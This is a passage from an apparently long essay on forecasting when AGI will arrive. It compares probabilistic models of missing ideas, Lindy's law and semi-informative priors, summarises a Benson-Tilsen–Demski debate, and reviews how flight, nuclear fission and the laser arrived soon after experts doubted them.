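François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI systems, believes that the focus on one method has already delayed general intelligence. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quotes him as saying that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Chollet said this in 2024, four years after GPT-3 appeared. Even if all work on other methods had stopped when GPT-3 appeared, only about four years of progress would have been lost by 2024, assuming that researchers could pick up where they had left off. By October 2026, the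 most that could have been lost is a little over six years. A setback of five to ten years therefore makes sense only if Chollet was including future neglect, or if the field had lost skills and people that would take time to replace.

The charge that concentrating on LLMs has delayed AGI also depends on how likely LLMs are to succeed. In 2022, Marcus's figures implied a 10% chance that AI needed no paradigm shift, and Alexander's implied 40%. As a rough test, we can use these as the chance that the favourite is right in the five-method example. Putting everything on LLMs then gives a 9% chance of AGI within 20 years with Marcus's figure and 35% with Alexander's, compared with 33% for an even split. So the two men could accept every other number in the example and still disagree about whether the concentration on LLMs had delayed AGI.

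The example treats the total effort as fixed, which understates how much LLMs have helped other methods. Their success drew a great deal of money into AI that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Without ChatGPT, investors might not have put billions into world models and other alternatives.

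## Estimating the wait when the number of missing ideas is unknown

More money for AI research may not help much if every method lacks an idea that nobody has had. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), separated forecasts that depend on insight from forecasts that depend on known work. Building a data centre is known work, so the builders can list the steps and compare each one with similar jobs. They may finish a year or two late, but are unlikely to be thirty years late. Nobody can list the steps that lead to an unknown idea. Mathematicians, for example, have proved some conjectures within a few years and others only after centuries.

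If LLMs can reach AGI with more scale and engineering, most of the remaining work is known, and past progress is a reasonable guide to how long it will take. If AGI needs new ideas, a forecaster has to guess how many are missing and how often such ideas are found, or use a method that doesn't require counting them.

### Several ideas in a row

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, believes, "though not super strongly", that we still lack several of the ideas needed for AGI. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he argues that people will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. We already have some of them, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training. Such ideas take deep original thought, and many can come only after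 earlier ones. By AGI he means a system that changes the world as much as humanity has, and in the same way, by figuring out how to figure things out. This is more demanding than doing intellectual work at human level.

He gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, and a further 40–45% chance over the 45 or so years after that. His median was about 2075, with a long tail because AGI might be extremely hard to make and civilisation might collapse first. He warned that these were rough guesses. They work out to about half a percentage point per year in the first period and nearly a full point per year in the second. He thought some ideas were missing in 2023 but didn't know how many, so researchers might find the last one within a couple of decades.

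For anyone who wanted a proper model, he suggested starting with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the total wait for *k* events in a row when each has the same constant hazard rate, *λ*. The chance that all *k* have happened within *t* years is:

1 − *e*^(−*λt*) × [1 + *λt* + (*λt*)²/2! + … + (*λt*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

The part after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than *k* have happened. A mixture averages the results for several values of *k*, weighted by how probable each value is. Suppose ideas arrive every 7 years on average, and that 1, 3 or 6 are missing with equal probability:

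| Missing ideas | Average wait | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 years | 51% | 76% | 94% | over 99% |
| 3 | 21 years | 4% | 17% | 54% | 97% |
| 6 | 42 years | under 1% | under 1% | 7% | 72% |
| 1, 3 or 6, equally likely | 23 years | 18% | 31% | 52% | 90% |

The average wait in the last row is 23 years, but the chance of finding all the missing ideas within 10 years is 31%. About four-fifths of that chance comes from the possibility that only one idea is missing.

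Someone who is sure that three ideas are missing has a similar average wait, 21 years, but a much narrower forecast. Being unsure of the number raises the chance of success within 5 years from 4% to 18%, and the chance of still waiting after 50 years from 3% to 10%. For someone who had been sure that only one idea was missing, becoming unsure would widen the forecast and move the median wait from 5 years to 19.

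The forecaster also learns something about how many ideas were missing as time passes. If 10 years pass without success, and nobody can tell whether any of the missing ideas have been found, the probability that only one was missing at the start falls from 33% to 12%. The average further wait is then 22 years, hardly shorter than it was a decade earlier.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the ideas must be found in order. If researchers could look for three ideas at the same time, each still taking 7 years on average, they would have a 44% chance of finding all three within 10 years instead of 17%. Benson-Tilsen says only that there are sequential bottlenecks between many of the insights, so on his view the chance may lie between these two figures.

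He also suggested adjusting the model for changes in the number of people doing original AI research. If that number doubled and ideas came twice as fast, the chance of success within 10 years would be the table's 20-year figure, 52%. He doubts that growth in the field has had nearly that much effect, because many new researchers work on scaling, applying and varying existing ideas, and because extra people can barely speed up steps that must happen in sequence. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, had argued that AGI is unusually likely in a period when computing power is growing so fast. Benson-Tilsen replied that this argument holds only if all the necessary inputs are growing, including original thought about intelligence.

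People can easily underestimate *k*. Some conclude that nothing is missing because they see no particular obstacle between today's systems and AGI. Benson-Tilsen replies that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing is blocking it from doing so. Others name one missing ingredient, such as memory or self-play, where a system learns by competing against copies of itself, but that ingredient may be several ideas. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered board games through self-play, for example, but Benson-Tilsen thinks the kinds of self-play found in evolution and in children's learning are much richer.

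The number of missing ideas could also be zero. LLMs have gained many abilities without anyone understanding in advance how they would work, so a forecaster should not assume that each ability LLMs still lack requires a separate discovery.

### Forecasting from the age of the last breakthrough

Alexander reaches much earlier dates without counting missing ideas. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how soon one as important as the transformer might come. He uses Lindy's law, the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) traces the rule to social commentary by the American journalist Albert Goldman about sixty years ago.

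One way to derive the rule is to assume that we are looking at a random moment in the thing's lifetime. If you pick a random house on a street and its number is 40, there is roughly an even chance that the street has more than 80 houses, because you were equally likely to land in either half. In the same way, the chance that a paradigm of age *a* lasts at least another *t* years is:

*a* / (*a* + *t*)

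The transformer was 9 years old in 2026. Setting the formula to one half gives *t* = 9, so the median wait for a successor is 9 years. A 25% chance that the successor has arrived means a 75% chance that it hasn't, which gives *t* = 3. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, and the same steps give a median wait of 16 years for something equally important, with a 25% chance that it arrives within about 5. He points out that 3 to 5 years is roughly how long people who expect LLMs to reach AGI think it will take. So on these figures, even someone who is sure that AGI needs a new paradigm could not dismiss it as distant.

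The answer depends on which breakthrough starts the clock. These are the results for the later entries on Alexander's own list of landmarks:

| Most recent comparable breakthrough | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Even chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
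| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Choosing a row means deciding how large the missing idea is, which is what researchers disagree about. LeCun, who expects AGI to use deep learning but not LLMs, might choose the transformer. Someone who thinks deep learning itself is a dead end would have to choose 1967 or earlier.

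The rule would have done badly at some moments. In 2009, the multi-layer perceptron was 42 years old, so the rule would have given a median wait of another 42 years for the next landmark. By Alexander's dating, that landmark came in 2010. In 2018, a year after the transformer, the rule would have given a median wait of one year for a successor, and eight years later he was still waiting for it. A few bad results don't refute a rule meant to hold only on average over random moments. But forecasters rarely pick a moment at random. People are especially likely to ask what comes after a technology while it is new and exciting, which makes their estimates too short.

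Landmark ideas are also easier to recognise in hindsight. The transformer's full importance took several years to become clear, so its successor may already exist in a paper that few people have noticed. If so, the remaining wait is only the time it takes to recognise and develop the idea.

Alexander regards his figures as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. If useful effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and continues to do so, applying Lindy's law to total effort instead of years shortens the median wait for the transformer's successor from 9 years to about 3, and the time until there is a 25% chance of one from 3 years to 16 months. But if Benson-Tilsen is right that original thought about intelligence has hardly grown, the median stays close to 9 years. Ideas may also become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Alexander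 expects growth in the field to roughly cancel this out, as he thinks it usually has in other sciences. If it doesn't, his figures are not an upper bound.

Developing the idea also takes time, though Alexander expects it to take less than the transformer did. If development takes 2 years, a working system within 3 years requires finding the idea within 1, so the chance is 10% rather than 25%. If it takes 5 years, as it did from the transformer to ChatGPT, the chance of a working system reaches 25% after 8 years rather than 3.

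The number of ideas has an even larger effect. If AGI needs two ideas as important as the transformer, one after the other, and the waits are independent, the chance of having both within 3 years is only about 4%. Independence is a little too pessimistic here, because finding the first idea quickly would suggest that such ideas are fairly easy to find. We can allow for this by treating Lindy's law as a constant hazard rate whose value nobody knows. If all the missing ideas share the same unknown rate, the chance of finding *k* of them within *t* years is:

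[*t* / (*a* + *t*)]^*k*

With *a* = 9, this gives a 25% chance of success within 3 years if one idea is missing, 6% if two are and under 2% if three are. If 1, 3 and 6 missing ideas are equally likely, as in the Erlang example, the chance is 9% within 3 years and 23% within 10. It reaches 50% by about 2059, and there is a 39% chance that success takes more than 50 years. This forecast is wider than the one in the earlier table because the rate of discovery is now uncertain as well as the number of missing ideas.

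The median of 2059 is closer to Benson-Tilsen's 2075 than to 2035, the date implied by Alexander's median wait of 9 years. Alexander's figure of 25% within 3 years therefore holds only if exactly one idea is missing and development takes almost no time. His broader point, that the need for a new paradigm doesn't make AGI safely distant, is better supported, because a 23% chance within 10 years is far too high to ignore.

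Alexander's second argument for early dates does not use Lindy's law. He expects that if scaling stops working, the leading companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress will then continue from where LLMs left off. This assumes that one of those proposals contains the missing idea. If one does, most of the remaining work is known and a short delay is plausible. But none of the proposals may work, and nobody can tell until someone tries them.

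### Starting from seventy years without success

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used a related method in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He asked what forecast would be reasonable for someone who knew when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it and that nobody had yet built AGI, but knew nothing about how AI works. They could start with a guess at the chance of success in the first year and lower it after each year without success.

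In the simplest version, if the chance of AGI in the first year is 1 in *N*, the chance in the next year after *n* years without AGI is 1 in (*N* + *n*). Suppose we count from 1956, when the field got its name at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and the chance in the first year was 1 in 300. After 70 years without AGI, the chance in the next year is 1 in 370, and the chance within 10 years is about 3%. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 50 instead, the chance in the next year is 1 in 120, and the chance within 10 years is about 8%. The starting guesses differed by a factor of six, but the yearly chances now differ by only a factor of three, because 70 years without AGI lower the optimistic guess proportionally more.

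This is closely related to Lindy's law. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the probability of no AGI in the next *t* years is 369/(369 + *t*), the same as Lindy's law gives for a paradigm 369 years old. The 299 years added to AI research's actual age represent the forecaster's initial belief that AGI is hard.

Davidson also considered measuring attempts by the amount of research or computation rather than by calendar time. Both have grown enormously, so recent and future years would count as many more attempts than earlier ones. If the next 10 years contained as much effort as the previous 70 combined, the 3% chance in the example would rise to 16%. As with Alexander's estimate, the result depends heavily on whether the kind of effort that has grown is the kind that AGI needs.

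Because this hypothetical forecaster knows nothing about rival methods, the estimate does not account for disagreement about them. It could therefore serve as the starting forecast in a calculation with Bayes' rule without counting the disagreement twice. However, it also ignores everything LLMs can do.

### Removing obstacles one at a time

Even forecasters who look closely at LLMs can disagree about how many ideas are missing and how large they are. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Benson-Tilsen debated this with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. Demski began with about a 50% chance of superintelligence (AI that can do almost anything better than people can) by around 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the work OpenAI and similar companies were doing would lead to AGI by then.

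Demski argued that the companies had already changed their methods when an old one approached its limits. A model trained only to imitate human writing can at best do what people write about a lot. In 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained on people's ratings, so the limit became people's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. The reasoning models that followed in 2024 learn from problems whose answers a computer can check. On such problems, a model can in principle improve well beyond human level.

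Benson-Tilsen thought that LLMs lacked a more basic ability, which was to come up with concepts for themselves. He said that a child works out the concept of a chair largely alone and learns the word afterwards, while an LLM mostly takes its concepts from human text. Demski partly agreed. He found that LLMs could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a good textbook but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a new way. He thought better training or larger models might fix this. Both men were describing the models of mid-2025, and models have become considerably better at mathematics since then.

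Mateusz, an audience member at an earlier live debate, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a remedy for each shortcoming that Benson-Tilsen named, but if new ones kept appearing, Demski should have expected more that nobody had yet described. Mateusz concluded that a confident forecast of early superintelligence needed a systematic understanding of intelligence that dealt with all the obstacles in advance.

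The first of Demski's two replies was that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like, so they can deal with each obstacle as it appears and don't need to foresee them all. This is a good answer to the claim that they need a complete theory first. But each obstacle still takes time to remove, and in the Erlang model the 7-year average already comes from retries. Unlimited retries make eventual success more likely, but they don't show that it will come by 2030.

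Demski's second reply was that researchers need only remove enough obstacles for AI to speed up AI research, and the rest could then be removed faster. Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up the relevant research but thought it unlikely to more than double the pace. He said most people never have the kind of idea he had in mind, and ten times as much spare time would not give them ten times as many. He also thought the companies were mostly working on something else, so speeding up their work would make little difference.

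Demski doubted that progress required such rare insights. Programmers can often speed up an algorithm ten- or a hundredfold by finding a few things to improve, he noted, and he asked why AI should be different. How often the missing ideas arrive matters at least as much as how many there are. By his count, major changes in how companies train LLMs had come about once every two years. If three more changes of that size would be enough, the Erlang formula gives a 46% chance of having all three within 5 years. If AGI needs three ideas that each take 7 years on average, the chance is 4%. Two people who agree that three ideas are missing could therefore differ by a factor of more than ten on the chance of having them within 5 years.

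Demski also expected the yearly chance of success to fall sharply after 2030, because companies could not keep increasing their spending on computing power so quickly. Benson-Tilsen asked why the probability should be concentrated before that date instead of spread over many possible amounts of further work. But most of Demski's probability depended on new ideas as well as more computing power. He would not have put the chance of superintelligence above 10% if training runs became 568 times larger by July 2030 and nothing else changed.

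Towards the end, Demski tried to describe step by step how superintelligence could arrive before 2030. He had just read *A Bear Case*, which forecast that further scaling would bring only subtle improvements to LLMs. He concluded that AI research assistants capable of major innovation would have to come either from one or two more major changes in training, or from scaling alone before the money ran out around 2028. He lowered his estimate to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen still thought that was too high. He said you would want to have seen a proof of concept for the core elements before predicting success within a few years, and he did not think LLMs were one.

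Benson-Tilsen had also argued that because we don't know how many ideas are missing, our forecasts should be spread out and therefore late. Not knowing the number is a reason for a wide forecast, but a wide forecast need not be late. Suppose all we know is that AGI is between 1 and 100 years away. If we spread the probability evenly over the years, the chance of AGI within 10 years is 9%. If we think a wait of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100, the chance is 50%. Benson-Tilsen's late median also depends on his belief that the missing ideas are rare and have to come largely in order.

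## Flight, nuclear fission and the laser: late agreement and quick success

Powered flight, nuclear energy and the laser all arrived within a few years of informed people calling them impossible, distant or unpromising, which is why Yudkowsky's essay cites the first two. But the experts were missing something different in each case. In 1901 nobody could control an aeroplane, and before December 1938 nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split. In 1959 physicists knew how a laser should work but disagreed about what to make it from. Some of the famous quotations about these inventions are later recollections, and a few have changed in the retelling.

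### Flight

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in America, published *Is the Airship Coming?* in McClure's Magazine in September 1901. He declined to answer yes or no, but he concluded that a machine able to carry even one man from place to place needed "some new metal or some new force". His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and he expected the first successful one to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

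The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out speed. Lift rises with the square of speed, so a machine twice as large can stay up by flying about 41% faster (the square root of 2), which takes about 41% more engine power per pound of total weight. Engines had already improved by much more than that. Octave Chanute, an engineer who built gliders and encouraged other experimenters, told the Western Society of Engineers that same month that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. Newcomb also had a counterexample nearby, since Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile in 1896.

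Chanute was introducing a lecture by Wilbur Wright, who had a very different idea of what was missing. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), Wright divided the difficulties into wings, power, and balance and steering. He thought engineers had already partly solved the first two. In the 1890s a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground, and it failed only because nobody could balance or steer it. Once somebody had solved that problem, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

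Experimenters disagreed about which problem to work on. *The Early History of the Airplane*, by the Wright brothers, describes two schools. Langley and the inventor Hiram Maxim, who spent $100,000 before giving up, worked on powered machines. Otto Lilienthal in Germany and Chanute in America worked on gliding. The brothers favored gliding, partly because they thought it wasteful to put expensive machinery on wings that nobody knew how to manage. Wilbur estimated that even Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years before he died in a fall.

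Lilienthal balanced his gliders by shifting his body. The Wrights rejected this because gusts push harder on larger wings, while a pilot's weight stays the same. They twisted the wings instead, so that one met the air at a steeper angle than the other, and used a movable surface in front to point the machine up or down. Twisting the wings sometimes turned the glider the wrong way, because the steeper wing met more resistance and slowed down. They eventually corrected this by adding a movable rudder at the back, and the pilot could then control roll, pitch and turning together.

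Their 1901 glider also produced much less lift than the published tables of air pressure predicted. Recognised authorities differed by 50% even on the force of wind against a flat square, the simplest measurement. That autumn the Wrights built a small wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end, and tabulated the lift of nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides with a new machine, some longer than 600 feet and some against a wind of 36 miles an hour.

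Those glides settled the main question for anyone who knew about them. The Wrights still needed an engine and propellers. Working out a theory of propellers took them months, but their first ones turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. The engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower, which was ordinary by the figures Chanute had given two years earlier. Its aluminium alloy block was the closest thing in the machine to Newcomb's new metal. On 17 December 1903, fourteen months after the 1902 glides, the Wrights flew four times. The longest flight lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet.

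Eight weeks before this, Newcomb had raised a new objection in The Independent, which Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints. An aeroplane stays up only because it is moving, at what he supposed would be several hundred feet per second, so he asked how it could ever stop without falling. He doubted that any inventor had put a workable answer on paper. But in December 1901 the engineers' society had published Wright's lecture, which described gliders landing on sand at more than 20 miles an hour without injury to machine or operator. Newcomb's guess about speed was also far too high. The longest flight in December works out at about 44 feet per second through the air, allowing for the headwind.

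The best-known attempt at powered flight was a poor guide to how close success was. Langley's full-sized machine had government money and an engine more than four times as powerful as the Wrights', but it fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. After the first crash, the New York Times suggested in an editorial that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. The Wrights flew on 17 December, 69 days after the editorial.

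Newcomb's best-known sentence about flight is slightly less wrong than it is reputed to be. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes it as proof that he had dismissed aeroplanes as an absurdity. In it, Newcomb denied that known materials, machines and forces could produce a practicable machine for flying long distances, which the Wrights' 12-second first flight did not disprove. He was still wrong, because by 1905 the Wrights had flown more than 24 miles without landing, according to *The Beginning of Human Flight*. He was also slow to change his mind. His *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) reprinted his essay on flying machines, and The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that he did not share the public's belief in great progress.

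### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The most quoted forecast about flight is Wilbur Wright's own, and it exists in three versions. In a speech in France in November 1908, he confessed that in 1901 he had told Orville that "man would not fly for fifty years". Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* includes the confession but doesn't say where he made it. *Not within a Thousand Years* compares the other two versions. Wilbur wrote that he had predicted people would fly, but not in the brothers' lifetime, while Orville remembered him saying that it would not happen within a thousand years. The magazine *Flying* dates Wilbur's written account of the 1901 season to about a decade afterwards.

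All three versions come from men who had succeeded by then, and their old pessimism made the story better. The documents from 1901 are less gloomy. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), a letter written the day he got home, Wilbur reports a result that "completely upsets our theories" about turning. He gives no date for powered flight and says the brothers may return to camp in October, though he calls this very doubtful. Four weeks later he told the engineers in Chicago that only one major problem was left.

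Wilbur probably did say something discouraging on the way home, since both brothers remembered it. But he said it after a bad season, and it may show only that even the best-informed people in a field get discouraged for a while. It is poor evidence of what he would have said if asked for a careful forecast.

Optimists also got dates wrong. In January 1908 Wright recalled, in another letter to Chanute, that three aviation enthusiasts in France had predicted two years earlier that the country would surpass the Wrights within three months, which it had not done. He still expected an independent solution to take at least five years. Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris that month, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel the following year. Whether these flights refute Wright's estimate depends on how much the French owed to reports of his work.

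Chanute had watched the gliders and could reasonably have expected powered flight soon after the autumn of 1902. According to American Heritage, the Wrights could bank, turn and stay up for half an hour by October 1905, but they remained almost unknown until they flew in public in 1908. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* describes crowds of thousands watching Wilbur in France that year. General agreement that people could fly therefore came about five years after the first flight.

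Designers took even longer to agree on how to build an aeroplane, and they settled on a design different from the Wrights'. The Wrights had put the elevator in front and the propellers behind, and they twisted the whole wing. Within about a decade, most designers had moved the elevator to the back and the propeller to the front, and were using hinged flaps on the wings instead of twisting them.

### Nuclear fission

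In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The Times printed the remark the next day. Rutherford was right about the method he had been discussing, in which physicists fired protons at nuclei. A proton that hit its target could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all of them missed, so the apparatus used much more energy than it produced.

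Rutherford may also have been more open-minded in private than his public remark suggests. In *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011), the historian John Jenkin notes that Rutherford advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, to keep an eye on nuclear research, perhaps because he thought it might matter for defence.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard later said that he had read the report in The Times and begun looking for a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more nuclei and release four. After 81 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934, but he knew of no element that would produce one.

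He spent years looking. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer any point in maintaining it. That same week Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin submitted a paper reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element with little more than half its weight. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus was splitting in two. Each split released about 200 million electronvolts, about 50 million times the energy from burning a carbon atom.

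Szilard saw more clearly than anyone what a solution would look like, but he gave up just as it was found. His despair in 1938 is better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than Wilbur Wright's in 1901, because Szilard acted on it and the letter was written at the time.

The discovery could easily have come earlier. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it without realising. That year the chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took up her idea in the four years before fission was discovered.

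Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at ten per cent in the first weeks of 1939, when physicists knew that uranium split but not whether it released neutrons when it did. Szilard, again the source, recalled some two decades later that Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and that when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Yudkowsky inverts the estimate, describing Fermi as ninety per cent confident that a chain reaction was impossible.

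Fermi's ten per cent was the probability that a chain reaction was possible at all, and it included no date. The later success does not prove that the estimate was bad, because one in ten possibilities given that probability should turn out to be real. Fermi went straight to the laboratory to find out, and by the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York, including his own, had found that each fission released two or three neutrons on average.

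Most physicists then accepted that a chain reaction might be possible, and began to argue about whether anyone could build something that used it. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. The useful kind, uranium-235, makes up 0.7%, and chemistry cannot separate the two. Edward Teller later recalled Niels Bohr saying that nobody could make a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory.

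In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a bomb would need about 600 grams of pure uranium-235. Earlier calculations, for natural uranium, had given tons. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, so their estimate was too low by a factor of about 80, but they were right that the amount was small enough for an aircraft to carry. In 1941 a British committee that had followed up their work thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test came in July 1945, so this informed forecast was about a year and a half too early.

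### Five ways to make bomb material

American planners in 1942 had five candidate methods for making bomb material and did not agree on which was best. Three methods separated uranium-235 from uranium-238. One spun uranium gas in centrifuges, another forced it through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster, and the third used magnets, which bend the paths of lighter atoms more sharply. The other two methods turned uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb, using reactors that slowed neutrons with either graphite or heavy water.

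The planners recommended developing all five. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, dropped centrifuges within months and later added a separation method that used heat. The barriers, the magnets and the heat process had begun as rivals for money, but all three contributed to the uranium bomb because one plant could further enrich uranium that another had partly enriched. Graphite reactors made the plutonium for the other bomb design. Centrifuges, which the project had rejected, are now the standard way to enrich uranium, so the choice of method in 1942 was a poor guide to which would prove best.

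The programme cost about $2 billion, and few fields can afford to settle a disagreement this way. AI has the money, but most of it is going to LLMs.

One faulty measurement may have held back the German programme. In 1941 Walther Bothe found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor, probably because his samples contained impurities. German physicists relied on heavy water instead, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the programme, since Germany also gave the work far less money than America did. In America, Szilard had pressed manufacturers for purer graphite. Fermi's team used it to build the first reactor, which ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, less than four years after the discovery of fission.

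A careful observer could not have foreseen that date in 1937, but could have made a much better forecast in 1939, since physicists published about a hundred papers on fission that year. Then the Americans stopped publishing on the subject. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that it had vanished from their journals, and he concluded that they were working on a bomb. An outsider who only counted published results would have thought that progress had stalled.

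### The laser

Einstein had worked out the principle behind the laser, stimulated emission, in 1917. An atom that has absorbed energy can release it as light, and passing light of the right wavelength makes it release more light of exactly the same kind. Normally more atoms are in the lower energy state than the upper one, so a material absorbs more light than it adds. Amplifying light requires putting more atoms in the upper state than the lower.

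Charles Townes and his students at Columbia University did this with microwaves in 1954. Townes says in his memoirs that two senior colleagues, Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, had come to his office a few months earlier and told him to stop because the device would not work. Rabi already had a Nobel Prize, and Kusch won one in 1955. This account, too, was written decades later by the person who was proved right.

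Townes and Arthur Schawlow published a design for a device to amplify visible light in December 1958. They proposed placing the amplifying material between two facing mirrors, so that light would pass through it many times and grow stronger each time. They also calculated how many atoms had to be in the upper state for the gain to exceed the losses, so anyone with a candidate material could now estimate whether it would work. Backers were optimistic, and when a small company called TRG asked the US Defense Department for $300,000 to build a laser, it got about $1 million.

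The disagreement was over the material. Townes's group at Columbia tried potassium vapour, a group at Bell Laboratories tried a mixture of helium and neon, and others tried crystals. In 1959 Schawlow argued against pink ruby, which is aluminium oxide containing a little chromium. When the chromium atoms in ruby emit red light, they fall to their lowest energy state, where nearly all of them start out. More than half of them therefore have to be excited before the ruby amplifies light. In some other crystals the light-emitting atoms fall to an intermediate state that is almost empty, so exciting a few of them is enough.

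Ruby looked even worse after Irwin Wieder at Westinghouse reported that only about 1% of the light energy going into its excited atoms came back out as red light. The amount of light a lamp has to supply is roughly inversely proportional to this efficiency. Theodore Maiman at Hughes Research Laboratories studied ruby to find out where the rest of the energy went, and measured an efficiency of about 75%. Ruby therefore needed only about one seventy-fifth of the light that Wieder's result implied.

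The ruby still needed a lot of light. Most groups wanted a laser that would run continuously, but Maiman saw that a short flash would be enough to show that a laser could work, and photographers already used very bright flash lamps. He put a small ruby rod with silvered ends inside a coiled lamp, and it worked on 16 May 1960, seventeen months after Schawlow and Townes had published their design. Maiman estimated that his project cost about $50,000.

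Lasers using other materials quickly followed. Researchers at IBM had one working by November 1960 that used a crystal containing uranium, and the Bell group's laser, which used a mixture of helium and neon, worked in December. Semiconductor lasers, now by far the most common kind, came in 1962. Researchers never agreed on one best material, because different lasers suit different jobs.

An observer who had read Schawlow and Townes's paper could have predicted a laser within a few years, but would probably have chosen the wrong material. The number of competing proposals was a good sign in this case, because only one of several fairly independent attempts had to succeed, and the published theory made it unlikely that they all shared a hidden obstacle.

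### Whether the principle is missing

Engineers could not have built a nuclear reactor before December 1938, because nobody knew of a nuclear reaction that could sustain itself. In 1959, physicists already knew the principle of the laser and only had to build one. Flight in 1901 was more like the laser than fission, since the British engineer George Cayley had described a fixed wing with separate propulsion a century before, but the Wrights still had to discover how to control an aircraft.

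It is tempting to assume that a missing principle means a longer wait. The dates do not support this:

| Invention | Basic principle | Result that removed the main doubt | First success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Fixed wing with separate propulsion, 1799 | Controlled glides, autumn 1902 | December 1903 |
| Nuclear reactor | Splitting of uranium, December 1938 | Extra neutrons, spring 1939 | December 1942 |
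| Laser | Stimulated emission, 1917 | Published design, December 1958 | May 1960 |

Once the principle was known, flight took 104 years, the laser 43 and the reactor 4. The reactor was five years away in 1937, when its principle was still unknown, while the aeroplane was more than fifty years away in 1850, when its principle was already half a century old. The waits in the last two columns are short, from fourteen months to less than four years, but people remember these inventions partly because success came quickly. The result that removed the main doubt is also much easier to identify in hindsight.

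Whether a technology's underlying principle is known is a better guide to how confident a forecast can be than to how far away the technology is. A forecaster who has a theory like Schawlow and Townes's can check candidates against a calculated threshold and reasonably expect success within a few years. If no principle is known, the forecast should cover a very wide range, allowing for both early and late success.

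### Which of these AGI resembles

AI has nothing like Schawlow and Townes's calculation for the laser. Scaling laws don't give a threshold at which a model could do nearly all intellectual work, so researchers can't tell whether closing the remaining gap would take one good engineering project or several. Someone who thinks LLMs can reach AGI with more scale and better training would compare AGI to the laser, but this uncertainty weakens the comparison.

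AGI differs from fission before 1938 as well. Physicists then had no device that produced even a little net energy from nuclei, whereas LLMs already do a good deal of intellectual work. Human brains also show that general intelligence is physically possible, as birds did for flight, but in 1937 nobody had seen a nuclear chain reaction.

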